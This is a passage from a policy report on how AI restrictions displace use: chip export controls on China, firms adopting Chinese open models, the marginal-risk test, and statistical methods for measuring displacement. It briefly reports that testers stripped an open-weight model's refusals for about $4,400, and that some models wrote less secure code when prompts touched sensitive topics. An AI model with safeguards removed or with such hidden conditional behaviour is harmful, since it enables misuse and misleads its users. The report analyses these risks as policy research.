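The rule applies based on who owns the customer, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by renting through a foreign subsidiary. BIS had already confirmed in May 2026 that its licence requirement for chip purchases covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5* (2026). The November rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS fears that some would end up in Chinese hands. American-owned buyers in those countries are exempt.

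Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence, so it is too early to see the full effect, but there are some early signs. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) appeared alongside a report that Asian data centres were approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. The hourly rental price of Nvidia's advanced B300 chip had fallen by 7% since the end of October. Losing Chinese customers would lower the price, but many other things could also lower it in a single month.

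### How much of the gap Huawei fills

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, offers the main substitute. Its chips are slower than Nvidia's, and the software for them is less reliable. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, therefore expected Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips when they could get them, and to use Chinese ones at higher cost when they could not.

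Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. They counted the cooling units in satellite images to work out how much heat the buildings could shed, and hence how much power the computers could draw. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to judge which chips were there. They estimated that the site held about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000).

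| Computing capacity | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| Huawei's Horinger site | 81,000 |
| All Ascend 910C chips sold by March 2026 | about 690,000 |
| Overseas capacity available to China in 2026 | about 1 million |
| Colossus 2, the largest American AI data centre | about 1.1 million |

Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, a SpaceX site in Tennessee, or about 12% at the top of the confidence interval. This compares single sites, and China could spread its chips over many smaller ones. But the rented capacity alone was larger than that of all the 910C chips Huawei had sold by March 2026, so Huawei could not have replaced it quickly. The 910C total is Cottier and Bye's sales estimate multiplied by their rating of each chip.

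Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much total computing power as Huawei. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's lead in usable memory will shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. But Nvidia's lead in computing power per unit of memory will grow from nearly three times to nine over the same period, so Huawei's overall disadvantage would only about halve.

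Chinese laboratories seem to be moving the work of answering users' requests to Chinese chips sooner than the work of training models. Answering requests is easier to move because it needs fewer chips working together on one task. In 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek still answered most requests on Western hardware, and that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of its next model. According to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, Chinese chips are already used to answer requests for popular models but are only beginning to be used to train them. Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, relays a report that DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia. The reported plan does not show how much of DeepSeek's work will move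 to these chips, so it does not give a diversion ratio.

American controls only partly explain the move to Huawei. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of the Nvidia H200, a more capable relative of the H100. Hart writes that Chinese buyers avoid American chips even where licences exist. Beijing has itself discouraged some purchases, so some of the demand for Huawei's chips would probably remain if the controls ended.

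### Slower releases and more efficient models

Moonshot, the Chinese laboratory that makes the Kimi models, usually leaves six months between major releases. Anonymous sources told The Business Times that it expected the gap to grow to a year or more if it lost overseas computing power entirely. Some licences may still be granted, but the expected delay suggests that Moonshot could not easily replace rented Nvidia chips with Huawei's.

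Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. One source attributed the delay partly to American developers becoming better at preventing distillation, which Chinese laboratories have used to train models on the answers of more capable ones. The source said the chip rule could now push the release into 2027. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also describes pressure from both the chip rule and the limits on distillation. When two restrictions tighten within months of each other, a later release date does not show how much each contributed.

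Z.AI responded in the meantime by releasing GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. It said a new design let GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. Export rules cannot stop a lab from using a more efficient design in place of more chips. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reports that US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but that analysts did not think this distillation was the only explanation for China's progress.

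Chinese laboratories also have less money than American ones. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Chinese companies would probably have bought fewer Nvidia chips than American companies even with unrestricted access, so the controls cannot explain the whole difference in computing power.

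### Do the controls slow China or speed up its independence?

Supporters of the controls point to China's shortage of AI chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, told a Senate committee that the controls are important for preserving America's technological and security advantages. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese laboratories that the controls hold back, argues that the US should not make it easier for China to catch up.

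Critics expect the shortage to create a stronger rival. Wilson Center's *America's AI Strategy* argues that Chinese companies have responded to the limits by developing cheaper and more efficient AI and by trying to lead in open-source models. Restrictions also give Huawei customers it might not otherwise have had. Laboratories that cannot buy Nvidia chips have to fix problems in Huawei's software, which they would otherwise have little reason to do, and any fixes they share with Huawei make its chips more useful to other customers.

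People disagree about whether the chip controls are working partly because some compare the best models, which suggests the controls are failing, and others count chips, which suggests they are working. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year while America kept a large lead in total computing power. A country with fewer chips can concentrate them on a few strong models, but it will have less capacity left to run those models for millions of users.

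It is harder to know what China would have done without the controls. Hugging Face notes that Chinese chip production had been under way for years before the current AI boom, and SemiAnalysis thinks Beijing knows it must secure its own supply. If China would have funded a domestic industry anyway, the controls sped up that work while causing several years of scarcity. The evidence that the controls slow China is stronger up to about 2028, because it rests on chip counts and on delays that laboratories themselves expect. The claim that they will make China independent concerns the 2030s, for which current production figures are a much weaker guide.

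### How American developers limit their models

American developers limit access by country, customer and what a model can do. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China. When OpenAI began blocking Chinese software developers in July 2024, Baidu, Alibaba and Zhipu offered them free use of their own models and help switching, Reuters reported. Anthropic later extended its ban to companies elsewhere that are majority-owned by Chinese companies.

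A developer may also withhold a model because of its abilities. In 2026, Anthropic did not make Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws, generally available. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reports that the Trump administration also restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models that year. Foreign customers who lost access had reason to look for a substitute, and displacement would be easiest to establish among them.

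### Why American companies use Chinese models

Most of the available evidence instead concerns American companies, which kept their access. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month joint investigation (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). It examined Airbnb, DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

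Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the US, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One of them powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, since anyone can download the models.

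Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, built its main model, Composer 2, on one from the Chinese company Moonshot. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. The House committees also found that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the past year on the leading site for open models, although a download is not the same as use. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere were chosen as illustrations, so their experience cannot show how common it is for companies to use Chinese models.

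These companies do not fit the definition of displacement, because they could have bought access to American models throughout, so no restriction had moved their use elsewhere. The chairmen attribute the adoption to low cost, easy customisation and performance close to the best American systems. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) describes the danger as a choice between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. Companies facing that choice would probably adopt the Chinese models even if every American developer dropped its limits on access.

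A developer that keeps its weights private prevents customers from changing the model or running it on their own machines, which may have led some of them to choose open models. But closed models were sold on those terms from the start, so customers who wanted weights were choosing a different product rather than responding to a new restriction.

Chip controls may have contributed indirectly to the move to Chinese open models, because a Chinese laboratory that lacks the chips to serve customers around the world can release its weights and let others run the model. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American chips and cloud services help these models spread. The House committees see a deliberate state strategy behind the releases, and the Chinese government has called for an open-source AI system with "international influence".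 Chip shortages and state strategy could both be motivating the releases, and the download figures don't distinguish between the two.

A competitive American open model would test the explanation based on price. If companies moved to it, price and customisation probably mattered more to them than who made the model. The chairmen said that US developers had yet to match the Chinese models' combination of price, performance and flexibility, IANS reports. In the independent ranking that the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones, according to Bot Mutiny. DoorDash said it could switch away from most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that replacing one built into a larger system could take up to six months.

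*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Such a ban would push users towards models that American regulators can more easily oversee. Experts quoted in *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, said that such scrutiny would raise costs for American companies and consumers. Compliance would also be difficult, because a contractor using a coding tool like Cursor might not know that it runs on a Chinese model. The chairmen therefore also propose an "AI bill of materials" listing what a product contains.

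### The marginal-risk test

Dangerous information and tools existed before open-weight models, so the risk from a new model is only what it adds to them. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues call this addition the marginal risk, and they set out six steps for assessing it:

1. Identify the threat, such as criminals using a model to break into companies' computers.
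2. Establish how much of this already happens without the model.
3. Establish how well existing defences, such as security updates, hold up against it.
4. Look for evidence of how much the model adds beyond both.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) sets out steps for assessing marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add beyond existing technologies. It applies them to earlier studies of several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and finds that the research was mostly too incomplete to establish the marginal risk.

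The same reasoning applies to withholding a closed model. Suppose criminals could carry out 100 successful attacks a month with publicly available tools, and 160 with a model that its developer is withholding. Withholding it prevents 60 attacks a month. If somebody then releases an open-weight model that makes 150 attacks possible, the release adds 50 attacks a month, and withholding the closed model now prevents only 10. But if the developer had already withheld its model for five months, that prevented 300 attacks.

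In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which had been withheld in April. The US standards agency NIST called Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks released so far. The marginal risk of its release was therefore probably large, since people outside the developers' control previously had nothing as good. Releasing Mythos Preview after that would have added much less risk than releasing it in April.

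As released, Zhipu's model refused roughly 95% of the harmful requests in a test. After testers altered it, at an estimated cost of $4,400, it refused 3% to 6%. Comparing models only as released would therefore miss most of the difference between an open-weight model and a closed one. Chinese models may also carry other risks. Independent researchers cited in the House report found that some wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics.

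The test is weaker when models improve in small steps, because each release raises the baseline for the next. If every new model makes 5% more attacks possible, each looks harmless beside the last, but ten of them raise the number of possible attacks by 63%. A developer could avoid this by also comparing its model with those available at a fixed earlier date, such as the year before.

### Do limits on closed models lower risk or move it?

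The main arguments for limits are the time they give defenders and the inconvenience of substitutes. Five months gives software companies a chance to find and repair flaws before criminals have an equally capable tool, if the companies use that time. As with companion chatbots, many people will not set up a substitute themselves, and a large open model also needs expensive hardware or a rented server. Closed services also keep records that can help investigators catch careless users.

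The argument against restriction is that the most capable criminals have the skill and motive to switch, and they then use a model that nobody monitors. In the earlier break-even formula, the share who move may be small, but each may do more harm than before. Gomes would also count the loss of information, because a company that refuses a suspicious request at least knows that someone made it.

In late September and early October 2026, several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions suffered breaches within days of each other. According to public reports cited by the House committees, the attacker used a Chinese open-source security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This case is evidence that attackers use open models. Limits on closed models would have shifted the risk to open ones only if a closed model had turned this attacker away and the attack would have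 failed with older tools, and the case shows neither.

No public data count the people who turn to open models after closed ones refuse them, so the diversion ratio for misuse is unknown. On the cyber evidence, open models lagged closed ones by about five months. Limiting a closed model helps most when developers and software makers use that delay to prepare for an open equivalent.

Limits can also drive away the people who fix security flaws. A security researcher whose legitimate request is refused by a closed model can switch to Zhipu's model, which comes without safeguards or support and perhaps with a licence that the employer's lawyers distrust. A developer can remove much of the reason to switch by giving vetted researchers fuller access while keeping the limit for everyone else.

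## How to detect displacement after a rule takes effect

Anyone who evaluates the other new AI rules will face the same lack of data as those who study open-weight models. To measure displacement, researchers need records of use on both the restricted service and its substitutes. They also need to estimate what users would have done without the rule, because chatbot use changes quickly for many other reasons.

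### What each data source records

| Source | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Search trends | Interest in a service or in VPNs, within days | People who go straight to a site; numbers of users or hours |
| App downloads | New installations | People who already had the app; use in a browser; whether anyone kept it |
| Location-based traffic estimates | Visits by apparent state or country | The true location of VPN users |
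| Device panels | The same people's use of many services | People who refuse tracking, often children; some private browsing |
| Surveys | Ages, motives and use on any device | Whatever people forget, hide or did not get a question about |
| Company logs | Every account and request on one service | All other services; the real ages of people who lied |
| Open-weight download counts | Requests for a model's files | What happens after the download |
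| Model-routing services | The amount of text each model handles for the service's customers | Customers who go direct; models on private machines |

Search trends give the earliest warning, but Brown and colleagues consider them better for showing the direction of a change than for measuring how much use moved between services.

Download figures miss anyone who switches to an app already on their phone, and they include apps that people install and soon abandon.

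VPNs can distort traffic estimates both in the state where a site is blocked and in the state used for comparison. Suppose 100 people in Texas and 100 in California visit a site every day, and the site then blocks Texas. Sixty Texans give up, and 40 switch to a VPN with a server in California. Estimates based on IP addresses show Texas falling from 100 visitors to 0 and California rising from 100 to 140. A researcher who treated California as unaffected would add its rise of 40 to Texas's fall of 100 and conclude that the block had cut use by 140, when it had actually cut use by 60.

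A device panel such as Comscore's avoids this error because it assigns people to the place where they registered. In the example, it would show Texas falling from 100 to 40. If both sources covered the same people, the gap between the panel's 40 and the traffic estimate of 0 would be an estimate of VPN use.

Panels depend on people agreeing to be tracked. eSafety offered phone tracking to a group of 3,036 children and their parents, according to its *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation Methodology Report* (2026). Both parent and child agreed in 940 cases, 318 children installed the tracking app, and 127 were still taking part at the end of May 2026. The app does not record web addresses, because those might identify the child. A child who moved from the TikTok app to TikTok's website would therefore appear to have left TikTok and started using a browser more.

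Surveys can cover every route, including a borrowed laptop, but the answers depend on memory and honesty. Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) asked Australian teenagers whether they had changed how they spent their time since the under-16 ban began. Their paper, *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, is the *British Medical Journal* study cited earlier for its figures on daily use. Depending on the age group, 8% to 12% said they spent more time with AI companions, and 23% to 40% said they spent less.

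Those answers suggest that the ban did not push many teenagers towards AI companions. But in every age group, including the 16-year-olds whom the law does not restrict, at least 23% reported spending less time, so much of the reported fall probably had other causes. Asking people how often they use a service now, and again later, relies less on memory than asking what has changed.

A company's logs don't cover its rivals, so a regulator can learn more by collecting logs from several companies for the same weeks. If a large companion app closes 10,000 accounts in a week and three rivals together gain 6,000 more sign-ups than usual, some users have probably moved, although the 6,000 may count some people more than once. Logs can also show users getting around the rule. If many new "adult" accounts come from phones that held a closed under-18 account the week before, the same minors probably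 opened them.

Download counts are the most accessible figures for open-weight models. However, one download may serve a hobbyist or a company with a million customers, and an automated system may download the same files every day. A rise in downloads after a closed service tightens its limits is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't show how many people switched.

Model-routing services, such as OpenRouter, let software developers send requests to many companies' models through one account. Some publish how much text each model handles, so their figures can show within days that customers have moved from a closed model to a company-hosted open one. But these customers are not typical users, and one popular app can change the totals.

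A model run on a user's own machine may leave no record of its use. Download counts don't include copies that people share on memory sticks. Tracking software might record that someone opened LM Studio, but not what they asked the model to do. To detect a shift to local models, researchers have to rely on surveys and on signs of harm, such as fake nude images that schools report to the police.

### A worked estimate

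Suppose one province restricts a companion chatbot and the others do not. Researchers measure weekly hours, in thousands, on that chatbot and its main substitute before and after the rule.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted service, province with the rule | 100 | 40 | −60 |
| Restricted service, elsewhere | 100 | 95 | −5 |
| Substitute, province with the rule | 20 | 50 | +30 |
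| Substitute, elsewhere | 20 | 28 | +8 |

A simple before-and-after comparison in the province would give a diversion ratio of 30/60, or 0.50. But the substitute was growing elsewhere too, and the restricted service was already losing users. Difference-in-differences removes these changes:

effect = (change where the rule applies) − (change where it does not)

In thousands of hours, the effect on the restricted service is −60 − (−5) = −55, and the effect on the substitute is 30 − 8 = +22. The diversion ratio is therefore 22/55, or 0.40. The remaining 33,000 hours stopped or went to a service that nobody measured.

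This method assumes that without the rule, use would have changed by the same amount in both places, which researchers call parallel trends. The assumption depends on whether they measure change in hours or in percentages. In the example it makes no difference, because both places started at the same level. But suppose the substitute had started at 40 elsewhere and grown by the same 40%, to 56. Measured in hours, it grew by 16 elsewhere, so the rule added only 14 in the province and the diversion ratio is 0.25. Measured in percentages, use in the province would have reached 28 without the rule, so the ratio is still 0.40. Researchers should choose the measure before they see the results, by checking which one fits the months before the rule.

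The diversion ratio is also less precise than it looks, because it divides one estimate by another. If the 95% confidence interval for the substitute's gain ran from 8 to 36, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.65, even if the loss of 55 were exact. The substitute would then have to be between 1.5 and 7 times as harmful per hour as the restricted technology to cancel the rule's benefit. That range is too wide to settle most arguments about whether a rule reduced harm.

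### Rules that start at different dates

When provinces or states adopt a rule one after another, researchers can combine many such comparisons, but an ordinary regression may combine them badly. Suppose Province A adopts the rule in January, and use there falls by another 10 hours every month that year as the company finds more underage accounts. Province B adopts it in June, and use falls by 30 hours in the first month. If the regression uses Province A as a comparison for Province B, it subtracts A's continuing fall and estimates B's drop as 20 hours instead of 30. *An Anatomy of Event Studies* (2024) notes that the conventional method allows such comparisons and can even give some of them negative weight.

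A stacked event study avoids this. For each state that adopts the rule, researchers build a separate data set, or stack, containing that state and others that have no rule during the period they study. They then analyse all the stacks together. Brown and colleagues used this equation for adult sites:

Y_itk = α_ik + γ_tk + Σ_τ β_τ × treated_ik × 1[week t is τ weeks from the block in state k] + ε_itk

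Y_itk is the number of minutes that device i spent on a site in week t, in the stack for state k. α_ik is the device's usual level of use, and γ_tk is any change that week that affected every device in the stack, such as a holiday. treated_ik is 1 for devices in the state with the block and 0 for the rest, and the bracket is 1 when week t is τ weeks from the block and 0 otherwise. For each τ, β_τ measures how much more use changed in the blocked state than in the comparison states. ε_itk is the remaining variation.

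Brown and colleagues measured each β against the week before the block. The estimates for Pornhub were close to zero in earlier weeks, which suggests the two groups of states had been moving in parallel. If they had been drifting apart, the later estimates would have included some of that drift.

The comparison states should stay the same for the whole study period, as they do in *Covariate-Balanced Weighted Stacked Difference-in-Differences* (2026). If a study follows each state for eight weeks, a state whose own rule starts in week 6 cannot serve as a comparison even in week 1. Otherwise the group would change partway through, and that change could look like an effect of the rule.

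Long follow-ups are harder when other states adopt the rule too, because fewer remain for comparison. Many states may still have no rule eight weeks after the first one adopts it, but perhaps few will two years later. Those few may also be unusual, for example because their voters strongly oppose such limits.

When some states adopt an age limit, researchers can also compare age groups within each state. *Stacked Triple Differences* (Hsieh, 2026) extends the stacked method to this case. Each stack has four groups, made up of under-18s and adults in states with and without the limit. Suppose use falls by 20 among under-18s and by 5 among adults in a state with a limit, and by 4 and 1 elsewhere. The estimate is (−20 + 5) − (−4 + 1) = −12. Subtracting the adults' change removes the effects of local events that affected everyone, such as an outage or an advertising campaign.

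Using adults as a comparison group works only if the rule doesn't affect them. Pornhub's blocks and ByteDance's withdrawal of custom companions affected adults too. In such cases, the fall in adults' use is also an effect of the rule, so subtracting it would hide part of the displacement.

### When only one place has the rule

If a single state adopts a rule, no one neighbour may be a good match for it. Synthetic control builds a better match from several. Researchers give each unaffected place j a weight w_j, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. They choose the weights that bring the combined place as close as possible to the restricted one in the period before the rule:

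minimise Σ_t (Y_1t − Σ_j w_j Y_jt)², over the weeks t before the rule

The estimated effect in any later week is the restricted place's outcome minus that of its synthetic match, Y_1t − Σ_j w_j Y_jt. Suppose two unaffected states had 80 and 120 users when the restricted state had 100. Weighting the two equally gives a synthetic state that also has 100 users. If the two states then rise to 90 and 126, the synthetic state rises to 108. If the restricted state has 60 users by then, the estimated effect is −48.

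*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* applied this method to the American age-check laws. To test the result, researchers can repeat the calculation for each unaffected state as if it had adopted the rule. If several of these states show gaps as large as the one estimated for the states that did adopt it, the estimate may be due to chance.

Synthetic control needs a long record from before the rule. With only three or four earlier measurements, many combinations of states will match the regulated state by chance and then diverge from it for unrelated reasons. This is a particular problem for AI because a chatbot may be only a year old when a government restricts it. The method also cannot match a place whose earlier usage was outside the range of all the others, such as the country with the highest chatbot use.

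### Just under and just over an age limit

An age limit creates a comparison of its own. A teenager who is 15 years and 11 months old is much like one who is 16 years and 1 month old, except that the rule covers only the younger one. In a regression discontinuity design, researchers fit one line to people under the limit and another to people over it, giving most weight to those nearest the limit, and measure the gap where the lines meet it:

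effect = (predicted use at 16, from the line for under-16s) − (predicted use at 16, from the line for over-16s)

If the two predictions were 70% and 85%, the rule would have reduced use by 15 percentage points among teenagers close to 16. The design does not show the effect on 12-year-olds, whose friends, phones and reasons for going online may be quite different.

Comparing people just above and below an age limit requires many people close to that limit. Barnes and colleagues had follow-up answers from 408 teenagers, but their main estimate of daily social media use relied on the 87 whose ages were within about 225 days of 16. The estimate was −5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −92 to +83. That interval is compatible with the ban nearly ending daily use near the limit, doing nothing, or greatly increasing it. Before the study, they calculated that about 450 participants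 would give them an 80% chance of detecting a 45-point gap in daily use, between 90% and 45%. Few rules that people can easily get round would produce a gap that large.

Some errors in age checks also shrink the gap between the two groups. Software that classifies a 15-year-old as 17 lets her in, and software that classifies a 17-year-old as 15 may shut him out. The design then measures what the rule achieved in practice, which is useful, but gives little evidence of what a more accurate check would do.

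### Anticipation, friends and national rules

All these designs can fail if people react before the rule starts. Suppose use falls from 100 to 90 after the announcement and to 60 after the start date. A study that begins the day before the rule will report a fall of 30 instead of 40. Users may also install a substitute as soon as they hear the news, before the baseline survey. Brown and colleagues checked for early reactions indirectly by comparing use 5 to 16 weeks before each block with use in the last four weeks before it. If people had begun leaving in those last weeks, use in the earlier period would have looked unusually high.

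The rule can also affect comparison groups. If under-16s leave a social network, their 16-year-old classmates may use it less, and researchers who treat those classmates as unaffected will understate the fall in use among under-16s. Older friends can also draw younger teenagers back. These spillovers could be large, since the Australian teenagers surveyed by Bursztyn and colleagues cared a lot about what their peers did. Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing whole schools or towns, or by choosing comparison groups whose members rarely know anyone the rule covers.

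When a rule covers a whole country, no unaffected region is left inside it for comparison. Researchers can use another country instead, as Bursztyn's team did by surveying American and Australian teenagers at the same time, according to a policy brief by ECONtribute (2026). But a survey that began after the ban can compare only levels of use, not changes. The comparison therefore relies on the assumption that without the ban, Australians would have used the platforms as much as Americans did. Surveying both countries before and after the ban began would require only the weaker assumption that use would otherwise have changed by the same amount in each.

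Another solution is to compare people by how heavily they used the product or service before the rule, as researchers did for OxyContin and for Britain's piracy blocks. This comparison fails if heavy users were about to change their habits anyway, for example because they tend to try new apps first.

eSafety plans to compare children who lose their accounts with children who keep them. That is weaker, because the two groups may have differed from the start. A child who does not bother to get round a check may have cared less about social media to begin with, and may have been less likely to look for a substitute. eSafety accepts that its study will provide better evidence that the law contributed to a change than that it caused the change.

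### The weighted displacement quotient

Criminologists have a simpler measure for cases where they have only counts from before and after a project. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*, introduced the weighted displacement quotient, or WDQ, in a study of burglary. It compares three areas: A, where the project took place; B, a nearby area to which crime might move; and C, a control area. With 0 for before and 1 for after:

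WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

The denominator measures how far crime fell in the target area relative to the control area, and the numerator measures the change in crime nearby over the same period. If crime fell in the target area, a negative quotient means displacement and a positive one means that crime fell nearby too. Displacement cancelled only part of the reduction in the target area if the quotient is between 0 and −1, and more than cancelled it if the quotient is below −1.

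Cahill (2011), in *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement*, applied that measure to public housing redevelopment in Milwaukee and Washington, D.C. She drew rings 1,000 and 2,000 feet around each site to see whether any effect faded with distance. At two Washington sites, crime consistently fell in the surrounding area as well, while the Milwaukee results were mixed and included some displacement. Online, the inner ring would be the services most like the restricted one, and the outer ring would be more distant substitutes, such as general assistants for people who had used companion chatbots.

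The quotient can mislead when the substitute is growing for reasons unrelated to the rule. In the worked example, A is the restricted service in the province and B is the substitute there. If C is the restricted service elsewhere, which fell from 100 to 95, the quotient is (50/95 − 20/100) / (40/95 − 100/100) = −0.56. If C is both services elsewhere, which together rose from 120 to 123, it is −0.47. Difference-in-differences gave a diversion ratio of 0.40 because it compared the substitute with the same substitute elsewhere. Bowers and Johnson list the choice of control area among the measure's problems, along with how long displacement lasts and whether the project caused the change nearby.

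Small effects also distort the quotient. If the rule had reduced use of the restricted service only from 100 to 94, the denominator would be close to zero and the quotient would be about −31, with the restricted service elsewhere as the control. Researchers should therefore calculate the quotient only when the rule clearly reduced use. Cahill recommends it to people with little time or statistical training, provided they treat the result as descriptive.

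The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* also gives a way to express the result as a total, called the total net effect:

TNE = [A₀ × (C₁/C₀) − A₁] + [B₀ × (C₁/C₀) − B₁]

With the restricted service elsewhere as the control, this gives 55 − 31 = 24, an estimate that the rule prevented 24,000 hours of use. Difference-in-differences gives 33,000. The first estimate is lower, again because it counts the substitute's ordinary growth as displacement.

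### How small a change a study can detect

A study may find no displacement because none happened or because the sample was too small to show it. For two separate groups of n people each, the smallest change that a survey can reliably detect is roughly:

smallest detectable change = (z₁ + z₂) × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the share of people who use the substitute at the start, z₁ depends on the significance threshold, and z₂ depends on the desired chance of detecting a real change. eSafety reported results from 803 children and used a significance threshold of .01 because it tested so many changes at once. That threshold gives a z₁ of 2.58, and an 80% chance of detection gives a z₂ of 0.84. If 30% of children used the substitute at the start, the smallest detectable change is 3.42 × √(0.42/803), or about 8 percentage points.

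eSafety surveyed the same children twice, so it could detect smaller changes than two separate groups of 803 would allow. Suppose the correlation between each child's two answers is 0.5. The figure then falls to about 5.5 points. A looser threshold of p below .05 would lower it to about 6.4 points for separate groups, but would let through more false alarms.

Displacement from an age limit may well be smaller than this, because only some people lose access. In eSafety's survey, 13% of children had an account before the ban and none three months later. If one in five of those children had taken up companion chatbots, use among all children would have risen by only 2.6 percentage points. Detecting a rise that small between two separate groups would take about 7,300 children in each, with the same starting level and threshold. The roughly 100 children who lost their accounts are the most relevant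 group, but comparing two groups of that size could detect only changes of about 22 points or more.

Samples also shrink. eSafety expects to lose about half its participants at each wave and to finish with 450 to 560 of the original 4,121 families. With 500 in each of two groups, the smallest detectable change rises from 8 points to about 10.

People do not drop out of repeat surveys at random. In the Social Research Centre's *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026), the company running the survey estimates that it could re-interview 78% of people from its panel of randomly selected Australians after two years, but only 8% of those from commercial panels. Teenagers who moved to services their parents would dislike may be among the first to stop answering.

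Large samples can also mislead if everyone in a state is subject to the same rule and the same local events. If a study has 1,000 users in each province and 1% of the variation in use is between provinces, each province's users provide about as much information as 91 independent people. Brown and colleagues calculated their margins of error by state for this reason, even though they had more than half a million devices. If only two or three provinces adopt an AI rule, estimates of its effect will be uncertain however many users researchers track.

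### A monitoring plan for an AI rule

If a country plans to bar under-18s from companion chatbots, monitoring should begin before the government announces the plan, with at least three survey waves over a year so that researchers can see the existing trend. eSafety, the Australian regulator, began writing to technology companies about its expectations in August 2025 but ran its baseline survey in the last weeks before Australia's social media ban took effect. It also says it did not have time to recruit a large enough random sample. A government that has already announced its rule can still buy older records from a device panel that was running before the announcement.

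The regulator should publish a list of likely substitutes before the rule starts. For companion chatbots, these would include smaller companion apps, foreign sites, general assistants, open-weight models, and the original service used under a false age. Surveys should ask about each separately, and researchers should add any new service that becomes popular. No single data source covers every substitute, so the plan should assign at least one source to each. Logs and device panels can cover the apps, while surveys will probably have to cover models run on home computers.

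The government can make the evaluation much stronger by introducing the rule in randomly chosen provinces and extending it to the rest six months later, so that researchers can compare the two groups directly. eSafety notes that a randomised trial of its law was impossible because the law took effect across the whole country at once. Some effects will still spill over, since teenagers have friends in other provinces, but researchers will have a comparison group of the same age under the same national conditions.

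Measures of harm should cover the substitutes as well as the restricted service. Researchers can ask children the same questions about sexual messages, encouragement of self-harm and contact from strangers on every service they use. They can also use test accounts posing as teenagers to see how each chatbot responds. eSafety plans to link survey answers to school test results and health records, which are less open to misreporting. But only 283 of the 3,036 children eligible at baseline had completed the steps needed to link their health records, so studies that rely on linked records need to make consent easy from the start. Anonymous national health records cover many more people, although they cannot show which children switched services.

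The first reactions are quick and may not last. The plan should therefore follow both the first weeks and the later years.

| When | What to collect |
|---|---|
| Year before the announcement | Three survey waves; device panel; logs from the main services |
| Weeks 1 to 12 | Weekly logs, panel data, searches and downloads |
| Months 3, 6, 12 and 24 | Surveys of the same children, with new recruits to replace those who leave; tests of the substitutes |
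| Years 5 to 10 | National health and school records |

eSafety's study runs for two years, although it expects some effects to take 5 to 10 years to appear. New recruits would keep the sample large enough, but researchers should analyse them separately from the children they have followed since the baseline, who are the only ones whose moves they can trace.

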